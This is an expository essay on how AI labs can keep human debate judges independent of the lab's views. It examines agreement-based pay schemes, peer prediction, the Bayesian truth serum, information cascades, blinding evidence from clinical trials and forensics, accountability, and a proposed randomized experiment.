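### Paying jurors to join the majority

Kleros, an online service for settling disputes, pays its jurors for voting with the majority. Unlike when jurors are paid for matching one random person, the cost of dissent also depends on the size of the panel. The table assumes that the payment is $1 and that every other juror votes independently, with a 70% chance of choosing A. These figures are illustrative and aren't Kleros's actual fees.

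| Jurors on the panel | Chance of being in the majority with A | Chance of being in the majority with B | Cost of voting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 51% | $0.40 |
| 5 | 92% | 35% | $0.57 |
| 11 | 95% | 15% | $0.80 |

A larger panel is better at cancelling independent mistakes, but it also gives judges a stronger reason not to dissent, and judges who conform are no longer voting independently. A laboratory that adds judges to make its verdicts more reliable could therefore weaken the independence that reliability depends on.

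This kind of payment makes more sense when jurors can expect the evidence to lead them all to the same answer. If two people disagree about whether a parcel arrived, a juror who wants to predict the majority should probably look at the delivery record. In a dispute about how much danger an adult may accept, there is no such record, so a juror might look for an answer that everyone else will also think of, such as the published policy of whoever runs the debate.

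### What people report when matching pays

Rewarding people for matching answers, which researchers call output agreement, became well known through the online ESP game. Two players saw the same picture, typed words for it without communicating, and scored when they typed the same word. The game collected labels for more than 100 million images, but it also gave players a reason to avoid specific words that their partner might not know. Waggoner and Chen (2014) point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that a player who recognised a woodcock might type "bird".

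Waggoner and Chen proved that this is a general feature of the method. Two people answer the same question separately, and each earns more the closer their answers are. There is always a stable outcome in which both give the best answer based on their common knowledge, which is what they both know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. The outcome is stable because either person would lose money by changing their answer alone. In this outcome, their answers leave out anything only one of them knows.

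Both judges in a debate have read the same arguments, but one may also have worked in mountain rescue and spotted a serious flaw in the climber's plan. That judge has no financial reason to use this knowledge unless the other judge is likely to reach the same answer. However, both judges may know the laboratory's published view. If each expects the other to record the laboratory's 6, then answering 6 pays both of them best, even if nobody at the laboratory would have penalised a 3.

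Reasoning about each other can even lead two people to give an answer that both know is wrong. Waggoner and Chen's example has three possible situations and two possible answers, here called X and Y:

| Situation | Probability | Right answer | What the first person knows | What the second person knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | X | It is 1 | It is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Y | It is 2 or 3 | It is 1 or 2 |
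| 3 | 25% | Y | It is 2 or 3 | It is 3 |

If the second person is honest, they say X when they know only that it is situation 1 or 2, because situation 1 is slightly more likely (53%), and they say Y in situation 3. When the first person knows only that it is situation 2 or 3, they are certain that the right answer is Y. But there is a 58% chance that it is situation 2, in which the second person will say X, so the first person says X too.

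The first person now says X in all three situations, so the second person should too. Both then always say X, although Y is right 60% of the time. In situation 3, they say X even though both know that the answer is Y. Always saying Y would have been just as stable, but they reached X by reasoning from each other's honest answers.

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no other payment method can be guaranteed to draw out more than common knowledge unless its designer makes assumptions about what people know and believe. Under very weak conditions, any method that cannot verify answers also has a stable outcome in which people ignore what they have seen. These results do not mean that people will always behave this way, and some methods may still work when their assumptions hold.

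Matching pay can itself produce honest answers under one such assumption, that every judge thinks their own opinion is the most common one. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives an example with the same figures as the $1 payment above, but reversed. A person who expects others to share their answer 70% of the time expects to earn 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for lying, so they don't have to choose between honesty and money. Judges who know they are in the minority do have to choose, and the laboratory would otherwise miss their verdicts.

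### How people respond to agreement payments

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews experiments on these payments and calls output agreement a set of "disguised guessing games". In the experiment closest to the problem of conforming judges, Gao and colleagues (2014) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk repeatedly report one of two signals. They paid the workers by comparing their reports with those of other workers, using a more elaborate rule than simple matching. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a fixed amount reported more truthfully.

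The experiment made dishonesty unusually easy, since the workers could see the possible payments and had many rounds to learn. Honest reporting also took no effort, whereas debate judges have to read long arguments and might skim them if their pay is fixed. The result still suggests that people may be honest even when they gain nothing from it, and that a poorly designed payment can make them less honest.

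The usual defence of matching pay is that it encourages effort. *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification* (2023) shows in a mathematical model that it can, if the other person also makes an effort. An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), which Lehmann also reviews, supports the idea for factual forecasts. Some of the 1,284 participants learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", a term from Tetlock's research on accurate forecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with fixed pay, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people whose pay depended on the actual outcomes.

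Predicting an expert group's forecasts worked well here because participants could reasonably expect them to be close to the truth. In a debate about values, the same payment would reward judges for working out what a respected group thinks, which is very close to paying them to use the acceptability heuristic.

These experiments tested payments and not dismissals, which could have a stronger effect.

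### Seeing how others voted

A judge can follow the majority even without payment, because other people's votes are evidence. Suppose the judges must settle a factual point in the expedition debate, such as whether a rescue helicopter could reach the route. Each judge's own reading is right 60% of the time. They vote in turn, see all the earlier votes and want only to be right.

The first two judges vote "yes". The third judge reads the debate as favouring "no", but two readings against one make "yes" 60% likely, so the third judge sensibly votes "yes" too. The fourth is in the same position, because the third vote contained no new information. Economists call this an information cascade. Later judges may add dozens of votes, but the total still reflects only two people's readings.

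If judges vote according to their own reading whenever it leaves the evidence evenly balanced, a long sequence of them will settle on the wrong answer about 31% of the time. A majority of 101 judges who voted without seeing one another's votes would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Sharing votes can therefore make the group much less accurate, even when its members have no wish to please anyone and nothing to gain from agreeing.

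Payment and visible votes can also reinforce each other. A paid judge who cannot see the votes has to guess q, and judges who guess differently may vote differently. If the laboratory shows that eight of the first 10 judges voted A, q is easier to guess, and the expected cost of voting B is about $0.60. Hiding the votes removes this information, but a judge who already expects 70% to vote A still has a reason to vote A.

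A laboratory could separate the two effects by randomly assigning judges to four groups. Two groups would receive fixed pay and two would be paid for agreement, with one group of each kind seeing the earlier votes. Comparing the two groups that saw no votes would show the effect of paying for agreement alone, and comparing the two groups on fixed pay would show the effect of seeing votes alone. If seeing votes made a larger difference to the judges paid for agreement, that would show that each influence strengthened the other.

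Unlike a list of votes, a discussion lets people give their reasons. The experts in Zhuge and colleagues' study could change their answers when a colleague pointed to evidence they had missed. The researchers had already recorded the experts' separate answers, so they could see how much the discussion changed them. If they had recorded only the consensus, readers could not have told whether the experts had agreed from the start or one of them had given in.

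### Peer prediction

Some payment methods compare judges' reports without simply rewarding agreement. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes one called peer prediction, which uses each person's report to predict what another person will report, and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

Their worked example is about product ratings, but the same numbers can describe debates. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of debate. One kind convinces 85% of judges that A won, and the other convinces 45%. Judges don't know which kind they are reading. A judge convinced by A should think there is a 71% chance that another judge will favour A, while a judge convinced by B should put that chance at 54%.

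A judge who favours B therefore still expects A to be the more common answer, and under matching pay would do better to vote A. Peer prediction uses a different score:

score = ln(the probability that the judge's report implies for the other judge's actual report)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A vote for A implies probabilities of 71% for A and 29% for B, and a vote for B implies 54% and 46%. For a judge who really favours B, the scores are:

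| Judge's vote | Score if the other votes A | Score if the other votes B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |

Voting A scores slightly higher if the other judge votes A but much lower if the other judge votes B. The honest vote, B, has the higher expected score. A judge who favours A can also expect a higher score by voting honestly. The laboratory can add a constant to every score to turn the penalties into payments, and can multiply the scores to make the incentive larger. The judges don't have to calculate anything, because the laboratory works out the probabilities from their votes.

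The laboratory must know how often each kind of debate occurs and how judges respond to it. The judges must share these expectations, care only about their average payment and believe that the other judges will be honest. Real judges may meet none of these three conditions, particularly when the question is a new moral one and nobody has reliable expectations.

Judges can also score higher by colluding than by voting honestly. If they all agreed to vote A every time, each would score −0.34, while honest judges average about −0.63. Workers in a study by Gao and colleagues discovered this kind of weakness in practice.

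Later methods try to remove the incentive to vote for the answer most judges are expected to give. The square root agreement rule, which Lehmann describes, divides the reward for matching another judge by the square root of the answer's popularity, so matching on a less popular answer pays more. Popularity here is how often two judges both give that answer. If it is 46% for A and 16% for B, a $1 reward becomes about $1.47 for a match on A and $2.48 for a match on B. A judge who favours B then expects about $1.15 from voting B and $0.79 from voting A. Honest judges earn $1.08 on average, slightly more than the $1 each would get if everyone always voted A. The rule still works only if judges share expectations and there are enough questions to measure popularity.

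### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the laboratory to know the judges' expectations in advance. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the judges will choose each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. For a judge who votes for answer k, the score is

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

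In the first part, x_k is the share of judges who voted for k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of all the judges' predictions for that share. The second part compares the judge's own predictions, y_j, with the actual shares, summed over all possible answers. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The weight α determines how much the predictions count.

Suppose 70% of judges vote A and 30% vote B, but every judge predicted 80% and 20%. The first part of the score gives A voters ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13 and B voters ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41. If α is 1, everyone loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, so A voters score −0.16 and B voters score 0.38. B voters score higher because their share was larger than predicted. If the judges had predicted 40% for B, B voters would have scored lower than A voters, so the method does not reward a vote just for being in the minority.

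Honesty can raise a judge's score because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. In the peer prediction example, judges who favour B expect 46% of the others to agree with them, while judges who favour A expect only 29% to vote B. A judge who favours B should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate B's share of the vote. With very many honest judges, that judge would expect the first part of the score to be about 0.15 for voting B and −0.19 for voting A.

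This argument assumes that judges start with the same expectations, update them rationally and trust one another to be honest. The original version also needs a large group, and convening one for every debate would be expensive. As with peer prediction, judges could sometimes earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers as by answering honestly. According to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, Prelec's group has applied the method to artistic judgments as well as to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts.

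The method is so hard to explain that in many experiments researchers have simply told people they would earn the most by answering truthfully. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it relies on people trusting the claim rather than understanding the payments. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, while those who actually had to donate gave 44%. A third group, who were told that honesty would pay, said 47%.

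Weaver and Prelec also paid some people for every name they claimed to recognise, including names the researchers had made up. This incentive led people to claim to recognise more made-up names, but the effect almost disappeared when they were also told that truthful answers would earn more. This suggests that a promised reward for honesty can offset another reason to misreport, which would be useful to a laboratory if its judges tended to give answers that would please it. In a student vote on donations, however, the same promise removed only part of the gap between hypothetical and real votes.

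A laboratory that spent months promising the same judges that honesty is the most profitable strategy could lose their trust, because the promise is true only if the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for the payment methods themselves is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet.

Even a method that worked perfectly would only make judges report what they believe. A judge who has come to share the laboratory's view while reading the debate with its staff in mind will honestly report that view. And even if the laboratory learns that 70 judges sincerely think the assistant should help the climber and 30 think it should refuse, the laboratory still has to decide whether the 70 are right.

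## Blind evaluation and other ways to keep judges independent

At best, paying judges gets them to report what they already think. To keep their thinking independent, a laboratory can use blind evaluation, which hides the evaluator's views from the judge, the judge's identity from the evaluator, or both. Medical researchers have relied on blinding since about 1950, and some forensic laboratories now use versions of it. Their experience gives a rough idea of what blinding could do for AI debate.

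### What a laboratory can hide

| Hidden information | From whom | Route it closes | What can still influence the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's view | The judge | Beliefs about the researchers, and guidelines that contain the view | Guesses and published policies |
| The judge's identity | The evaluator | Rewards and penalties for particular verdicts, on all three routes | A view the judge has already adopted |
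| Other judges' verdicts | The judge, until committing to a verdict | Majority verdicts | Expectations about how others will vote |
| The side the laboratory favours | The staff who run the session | Beliefs about the researchers that come from staff remarks | Cues in the written materials |

The third row is the easiest to apply, because the laboratory only has to collect each verdict before showing the judge any others. The fourth takes more planning. A trainer who doesn't know that the laboratory would rate the expedition a 6 has no reason to praise a 6 more warmly than a 3, but may reveal their own opinion instead. The laboratory could ask trainers to comment on how a judge handled the arguments before they see the judge's score.

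### Anonymous verdicts

Anonymity lets a judge who privately favours a 3 record it safely, but a judge who has come to share the laboratory's view will still write a higher number. Anonymity is also harder to arrange for employees than for students in a single session, because the laboratory has to know whom to pay. An outside company could recruit and pay the judges and pass on their verdicts under code numbers. Even then, if all 12 judges on a panel vote to help the climber, anyone who knows who was on the panel knows how each of them voted. A written explanation that mentions years in mountain rescue may also identify its author.

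The main drawback of anonymity is that nobody can ask a judge to explain a verdict, so the laboratory would lose the benefits of accountability. Tetlock and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression. In a debate, a judge who clings to first impressions gives an advantage to whoever speaks first.

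The outside company could still check for carelessness by including some factual debates with known answers. It would tell the laboratory only whether the judge with each code number had passed, so nobody would need to grade a judge's verdicts on values.

### An evaluator with a hidden view

The 1989 experiment suggests that hiding the evaluator's view from judges is better than removing the evaluator. People who knew they might have to explain themselves, but didn't know what the evaluator thought, thought in more complex ways than people who answered anonymously, and their average opinion hardly differed.

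However, the experiment had only about 40 people in each group. Judging by the precision of the paper's other comparisons, the true difference in opinion could plausibly be anywhere from half a point lower to a quarter of a point higher. The average could also have stayed the same because people guessed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

More complex thought is not necessarily more accurate either, as the experiment on predicting students' grades showed. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), cite other cases in which accountability made people worse at a task or more timid. In one, people became more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning. In another, they avoided options with unknown odds, whether or not that was sensible. Nobody knows the exact odds of a solo winter climb, so a judge who expects questions might lean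 toward refusing to help whatever the evaluator thinks, and hiding the laboratory's 6 would not prevent that.

### Two findings from clinical trials

Doctors who test a treatment often judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's condition has improved. If they know who received the new treatment and hope it works, they may decide unclear cases in its favour. Blinding keeps them from knowing who received it. A debate judge who doesn't know which answer the laboratory favours is blinded in a similar way.

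The most direct way to measure the effect is to have blinded and non-blinded assessors judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials with usable data from both kinds of assessor, covering 4,391 patients. For each trial, they calculated

ratio = odds ratio from non-blinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

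The odds ratio is the odds that the new treatment fails divided by the odds that the comparison treatment fails, so a lower number makes the new treatment look better. Dividing the non-blinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gives a number below 1 when the non-blinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment.

A few changed judgments can greatly affect this figure. Suppose each treatment has 100 patients, and blinded assessors record 30 failures with the new treatment and 40 with the old one. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60) = 0.64. If non-blinded assessors count eight of the 30 failures as successes, it falls to (22/78) / (40/60) = 0.42. Dividing the second odds ratio by the first gives 0.66, although the assessors disagree about only 4% of the patients.

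The average ratio across the 21 trials was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. In the typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the discrepancy. In the 12 trials that allowed the comparison, blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. A laboratory therefore shouldn't be reassured if judges who know its view usually agree with judges who don't, because two changed votes are enough to reverse the majority when 100 judges divide 51 to 49.

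Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did not find this effect in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials from 142 published meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials). For assessors who judged subjective outcomes, the average ratio of estimated treatment effects between unblinded and blinded trials was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so trials showed about the same benefits whether or not assessors were blinded. The result surprised the researchers, who still recommended blinding until someone had repeated the study.

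Three things could explain the disagreement. Trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways that conceal the bias. For example, a trial under everyday clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding, and may also find a smaller benefit because patients take their medicine less reliably. Moustgaard and colleagues may also have misclassified some trials, and assessors sometimes discover who received which treatment, both of which would make blinding look less useful. Finally, the earlier study could be misleading, because few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual.

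The two results conflict less than they appear to, because both intervals include values between 0.86 and 0.96. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later combined three reviews covering 83 trials in which both kinds of assessor judged the same outcome. They found an average ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) and had moderate confidence in it. Only one of their estimates compared different trials and adjusted for other differences in design. It was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), and they had very low confidence in it. Knowing the treatment probably does bias assessors, but considerably less than the 36% figure suggested.

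The effect also varied between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4, perhaps because some assessors had strong hopes for the treatment and others had none. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advised against using their average to correct the results of a particular trial.

The trials do not establish that blinding matters most for judgments with the least factual basis, which would make it especially valuable for debates about values. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a stronger bias for highly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but a test for a link between bias and subjectivity was not statistically significant. Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear pattern. The trials also cannot show how assessors behave when a question has no factual answer, because even a highly subjective medical outcome, such as a depression score, concerns the condition of a real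 patient.

### Evidence first, opinions later

Forensic examiners have a problem closer to a debate judge's, because other people's conclusions can influence their reading of the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments when they re-examined the prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a review found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

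Some crime laboratories now withhold information that examiners don't need, such as a confession. But they cannot withhold everything, because an examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprint to compare it with the one from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they see the suspect's material, so the suspect's features do not guide what they notice. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the questioned document before seeing samples of the suspect's handwriting. The FBI moved toward this order partly because it was criticized for circular reasoning after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield.

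An expanded version of the procedure adds rules for ordering the remaining information, putting the less biasing, more objective and more relevant items first. *Operation makalu air crash* applies these rules to identifying crash victims from their teeth. If examiners learn from old dental records that a missing passenger had a gap between the upper front teeth, they may be too ready to see one in a victim, so they should examine the victim's teeth first.

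A debate judge could follow a similar sequence:

| Step | What the judge reads | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the debate | A first verdict, with reasons |
| 2 | The laboratory's guideline | A second verdict |
| 3 | Other judges' verdicts and reasons | A third verdict |

The laboratory would keep all three verdicts and not let the judge change an earlier one. If a judge recorded a 3, then a 5, then another 5, the laboratory would know that reading the guideline moved this judge by two points and that the other judges had no further effect. It could use the first verdict to learn what a person concludes after hearing both sides, and the second to apply its policy.

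Wilks's experiment with auditors supports this order, since auditors who learned a partner's view before they evaluated the evidence interpreted it in favour of that view. The 1989 experiment did not test what happens when people commit themselves first and learn the views later. People who rated the policies before listing their thoughts did not shift toward their audience, but they already knew the audience's views when they gave their ratings. The fingerprint experiment does not show how well the remedy works either, because the 17% figure measures only the problem.

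The sequence also works well only once for each guideline. A judge who has read the laboratory's rule about dangerous activities will remember it at step 1 of the next debate on a similar subject. A large laboratory could avoid this by keeping two groups of judges, one that never sees the guideline and one that applies it. It could no longer compare each judge's own verdicts with and without the guideline, but it could still compare the two groups' averages.

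Judges who have committed to a 3, and expect to explain it, may also defend it against a good argument in the guideline. Their second verdicts would then understate how convincing the guideline is to someone with an open mind.

Some forensic examiners object to blind evaluation because they think background information makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the process mathematically. If irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, even a slightly lower standard can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. If a confession has already influenced the fingerprint evidence, a court that also hears about the confession separately would count it twice. An AI laboratory makes the same mistake if it treats a debate judge's verdict as support for its view when the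 judge took that view into account.

### What judges will still find out

All of these arrangements depend on judges not knowing something, and many judges will work it out. They can guess the laboratory's view from the way it phrases a question, or read its published policies. The laboratory should measure how well its blinding works. It could show the instructions, but not the debate, to 100 people like its judges and ask which side they think the laboratory favours. If 65 answer correctly, the instructions or the laboratory's reputation probably revealed its view, since guessing would produce a result that far from 50 less than 1% of the time. Asking the judges after the debate would be less informative, because people who have just reached a verdict may assume the laboratory agrees with them.

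Guidelines are difficult to hide completely, because judges have to know what the numbers on the scale mean, whether they may look things up and what to do if a debater invents a fact. None of this indicates whether they should help the climber, so the laboratory can give them these instructions at the start and hold back the ranking of values and the worked examples until step 2. But some procedural instructions also hint at the laboratory's views. An instruction to ignore "exaggerated" claims of danger, for instance, suggests that the laboratory expects the debater arguing for refusal to exaggerate.

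A laboratory should publish its policies anyway, so it could choose debates that the policies do not settle. A judge who has read the policies would then still have to think. But this would leave out the debates the laboratory needs if it is training a model to handle cases its policies cover.

### Evaluators who disagree with each other

If judges will learn their evaluators' views anyway, the laboratory can give them two evaluators with opposite views. One might be known to think the expedition deserves a 2 and the other a 6. In the earlier model of a single verdict, the judge weighed their own reading s against one evaluator's view v. With two evaluators, the verdict becomes

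r = (as + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂) / (a + b₁ + b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights the judge gives to each evaluator's approval. Suppose honesty still has a weight of 2 and the two evaluators share the weight of 1 equally. A judge who privately favours a 3 records (6 + 1 + 3) / 3, or about 3.3, compared with 4 when the only evaluator favours a 6.

In this case, the panel pulls every verdict toward the average of its members' views, which is 4. Scores of 2 become 2.7 and scores of 5 become 4.7. No judge crosses the midpoint, so each judge still picks the debater they think should win, but the verdicts look less decisive than the judges' actual views.

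This protection fails if one evaluator matters more to the judge. Suppose the evaluator who favours a 6 also decides who gets more work, so the judge gives that evaluator's view a weight of 0.8 and the other's a weight of 0.2. A judge who privately favours a 3.5 then records about 4.1, and the debater the judge thinks should lose wins. For the protection to work, the two evaluators would need equal power over the judge's pay and dismissal, as well as opposite opinions.

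Judges facing a divided panel can also evade the question. A score of 4, the midpoint, offends neither evaluator, produces no winner and requires little thought. Vague reasons that would fit either answer have the same appeal. It would be better to keep the midpoint than to remove it, because without it a judge who wants to stay out of the argument might choose a 3 or a 5 almost at random. The laboratory could then compare how often judges choose the midpoint under a divided panel and under a single evaluator whose view they do not know. A much higher rate with the panel would suggest that it encourages evasion. Some judges might instead work harder to find a position that takes both objections seriously, so the laboratory should read the reasons as well as count the scores.

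A panel of evaluators who disagree with each other can be useful even if judges never meet them. For disputes over intelligence reports, Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recommend adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. No test can establish how much danger an adult may accept, but two evaluators who disagree about the expedition could still agree on the wording of the question, the choice of debates and the instructions for judges before anyone votes. Each would have a reason to remove cues that favour the other's answer.

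### Accountability for the reasoning

A laboratory can also use process accountability, under which judges justify how they reached a verdict. American intelligence agencies have similar standards for their analysts. According to the 2011 chapter by Tetlock and Mellers, analysts must explain how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations where appropriate. The standards also call for accurate judgments, but include the caveat that accuracy is sometimes difficult to establish.

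The usual alternative is to hold people accountable for outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true. Tetlock and Mellers explain that this can be unfair, because analysts cannot control surprises, and can lead to cheating, because people find ways to improve the numbers without doing better work. Heinz, for example, gave division managers bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which cost the company money.

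Evidence that process accountability improves judgment is encouraging but incomplete. Tetlock and Mellers cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) among the findings that accountability can improve calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right. Calibration cannot be measured for verdicts on values, because it requires a right answer. Silva and Simões's experiment is closer to the problem, since people who had to account for how they judged an ethical decision seemed to rely less on its outcome.

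Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can turn into rituals that make an organisation look careful, and that people may spend their effort on impressing superiors. They suggest countering this with some accountability for outcomes. A forecaster who follows every rule but is usually wrong will eventually stand out. But in debates about values, there would be no record of errors to expose a judge who writes excellent explanations for whatever the laboratory wants.

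A reviewer who thinks the expedition deserves a 6 may honestly find the reasoning behind a 3 weak, so judges who want good marks for their reasoning still have to think about the reviewer's opinion. Tetlock and Mellers note that supervisors' expectations about the outcome can affect how they judge the process.

A laboratory could test whether the verdict affects how its reviewers rate reasoning. It would choose explanations that discuss both sides evenly, randomly attach a score of 3 to half of the copies and a score of 6 to the other half, and ask reviewers to rate the reasoning. If the copies with a 6 receive better marks, the reviewers are grading the verdict. The laboratory could then remove the score before review, though many explanations would reveal it anyway.

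More specific questions would leave less room for the reviewer's opinion. A reviewer could check whether the judge stated each debater's strongest argument in terms the debater would accept, and whether the judge relied on a claim the opponent had refuted. Reviewers with different views on expeditions should usually agree on these points. A judge could pass every check and still conform, but they would at least need to understand the argument they rejected.

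Verdicts can also become less consistent when the criticism judges receive keeps changing, even if their thinking does not improve. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat, then for raising false alarms. The agencies respond by changing how much evidence they require for a warning, which reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other without making them better at recognising threats. If a laboratory criticised its judges for leniency after an accident and for strictness after customers complained, the judges' scores could rise and fall in the same way.

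### Instructions to be accurate

Telling judges to aim for accuracy takes little effort. In the business decision described earlier, however, focusing on accuracy helped people resist a colleague's poor suggestion only if they also expected to explain themselves, so a laboratory should also tell judges that they will have to explain their decisions.

On a value question, some judges may take "be accurate" to mean giving the answer that the laboratory's experts would give. A clearer instruction would be "Record the answer you find best supported after reading both sides, even if you expect the reviewer to disagree." Judges will believe the last clause only if the laboratory keeps employing people who disagree with it.

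### A direct test

An experiment could show whether debate judges really move toward an evaluator's known view, and whether hiding the view helps. Researchers would randomly assign judges to four groups:

- **Favours A.** Judges learn that the person who may question them about their verdict favours answer A.
- **Favours B.** Judges learn that this person favours answer B.
- **Undisclosed.** Judges learn that somebody may question them, but not what that person thinks.
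- **Anonymous.** Judges submit verdicts under code numbers, and nobody will question them.

All four groups would read the same debates on value questions and choose between A and B. The researchers would first test the debates on other people and select those that divide readers about evenly. No answer key is necessary. If more judges choose A in the first group than in the second, the evaluator's view must have made the difference, because the judges were assigned to groups at random.

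The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by recruiting two real evaluators who disagree and assigning each judge to one of them. They could also tell everyone in the three accountable groups in advance that a random 10% of them will be questioned, and then question that 10%. Neither the staff who run the sessions nor anyone who scores the written reasons should know which group a judge is in.

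The number of judges depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 50% of judges choose A when they don't know the evaluator's view, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% when they know that the evaluator favours A. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The number of judges in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

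The first two numbers are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Four groups of 385 make 1,540 judges, about three times as many as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 judges in each group. Comparing the first two groups takes fewer judges because the evaluators influence judges in opposite directions. If one raises the share choosing A to 60% and the other lowers it to 40%, about 95 judges in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

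Different patterns would support different remedies. The figures here are invented and show the percentage of each group choosing A:

| Favours A | Favours B | Undisclosed | Anonymous | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | Judges move toward a known view, and hiding it prevents this |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 | Judges assume the evaluator favours A unless they hear otherwise |
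| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | Expecting questions pushes judges toward A, whatever the evaluator thinks |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Any effect is probably too small for this experiment to detect |

In the second case, hiding the view would not help, and the laboratory would do better to use anonymous verdicts or a divided panel. The third case might occur if A were the cautious answer and judges found it easier to defend.

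The researchers could also learn whether judges change their minds or only their reported answers. They would tell half the judges in the first two groups, after those judges have read the debate but before they vote, that their votes are now anonymous and nobody will question them. If the 20-point gap between the groups disappears among these judges, the others were probably misreporting their opinions. If it remains, the evaluator's view had probably changed how judges read the debate. With about 192 judges in each half, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a complete disappearance, but they could easily miss a gap that shrank by half.

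After the main debate, each judge should also read a factual one, keeping the same evaluator. Only the researchers should see the answer key. This would show whether judges with an undisclosed evaluator are more accurate than anonymous judges, which can't be determined from the 1989 complexity scores.

A single session would still be weak evidence of how judges behave after a year at a laboratory. A laboratory could randomly assign new judges to evaluators whose views are either known or undisclosed, then compare the two groups' verdicts in the first week and again after six months. If the judges who weren't told their evaluators' views had drifted toward the laboratory's view by then, they had probably worked it out themselves.
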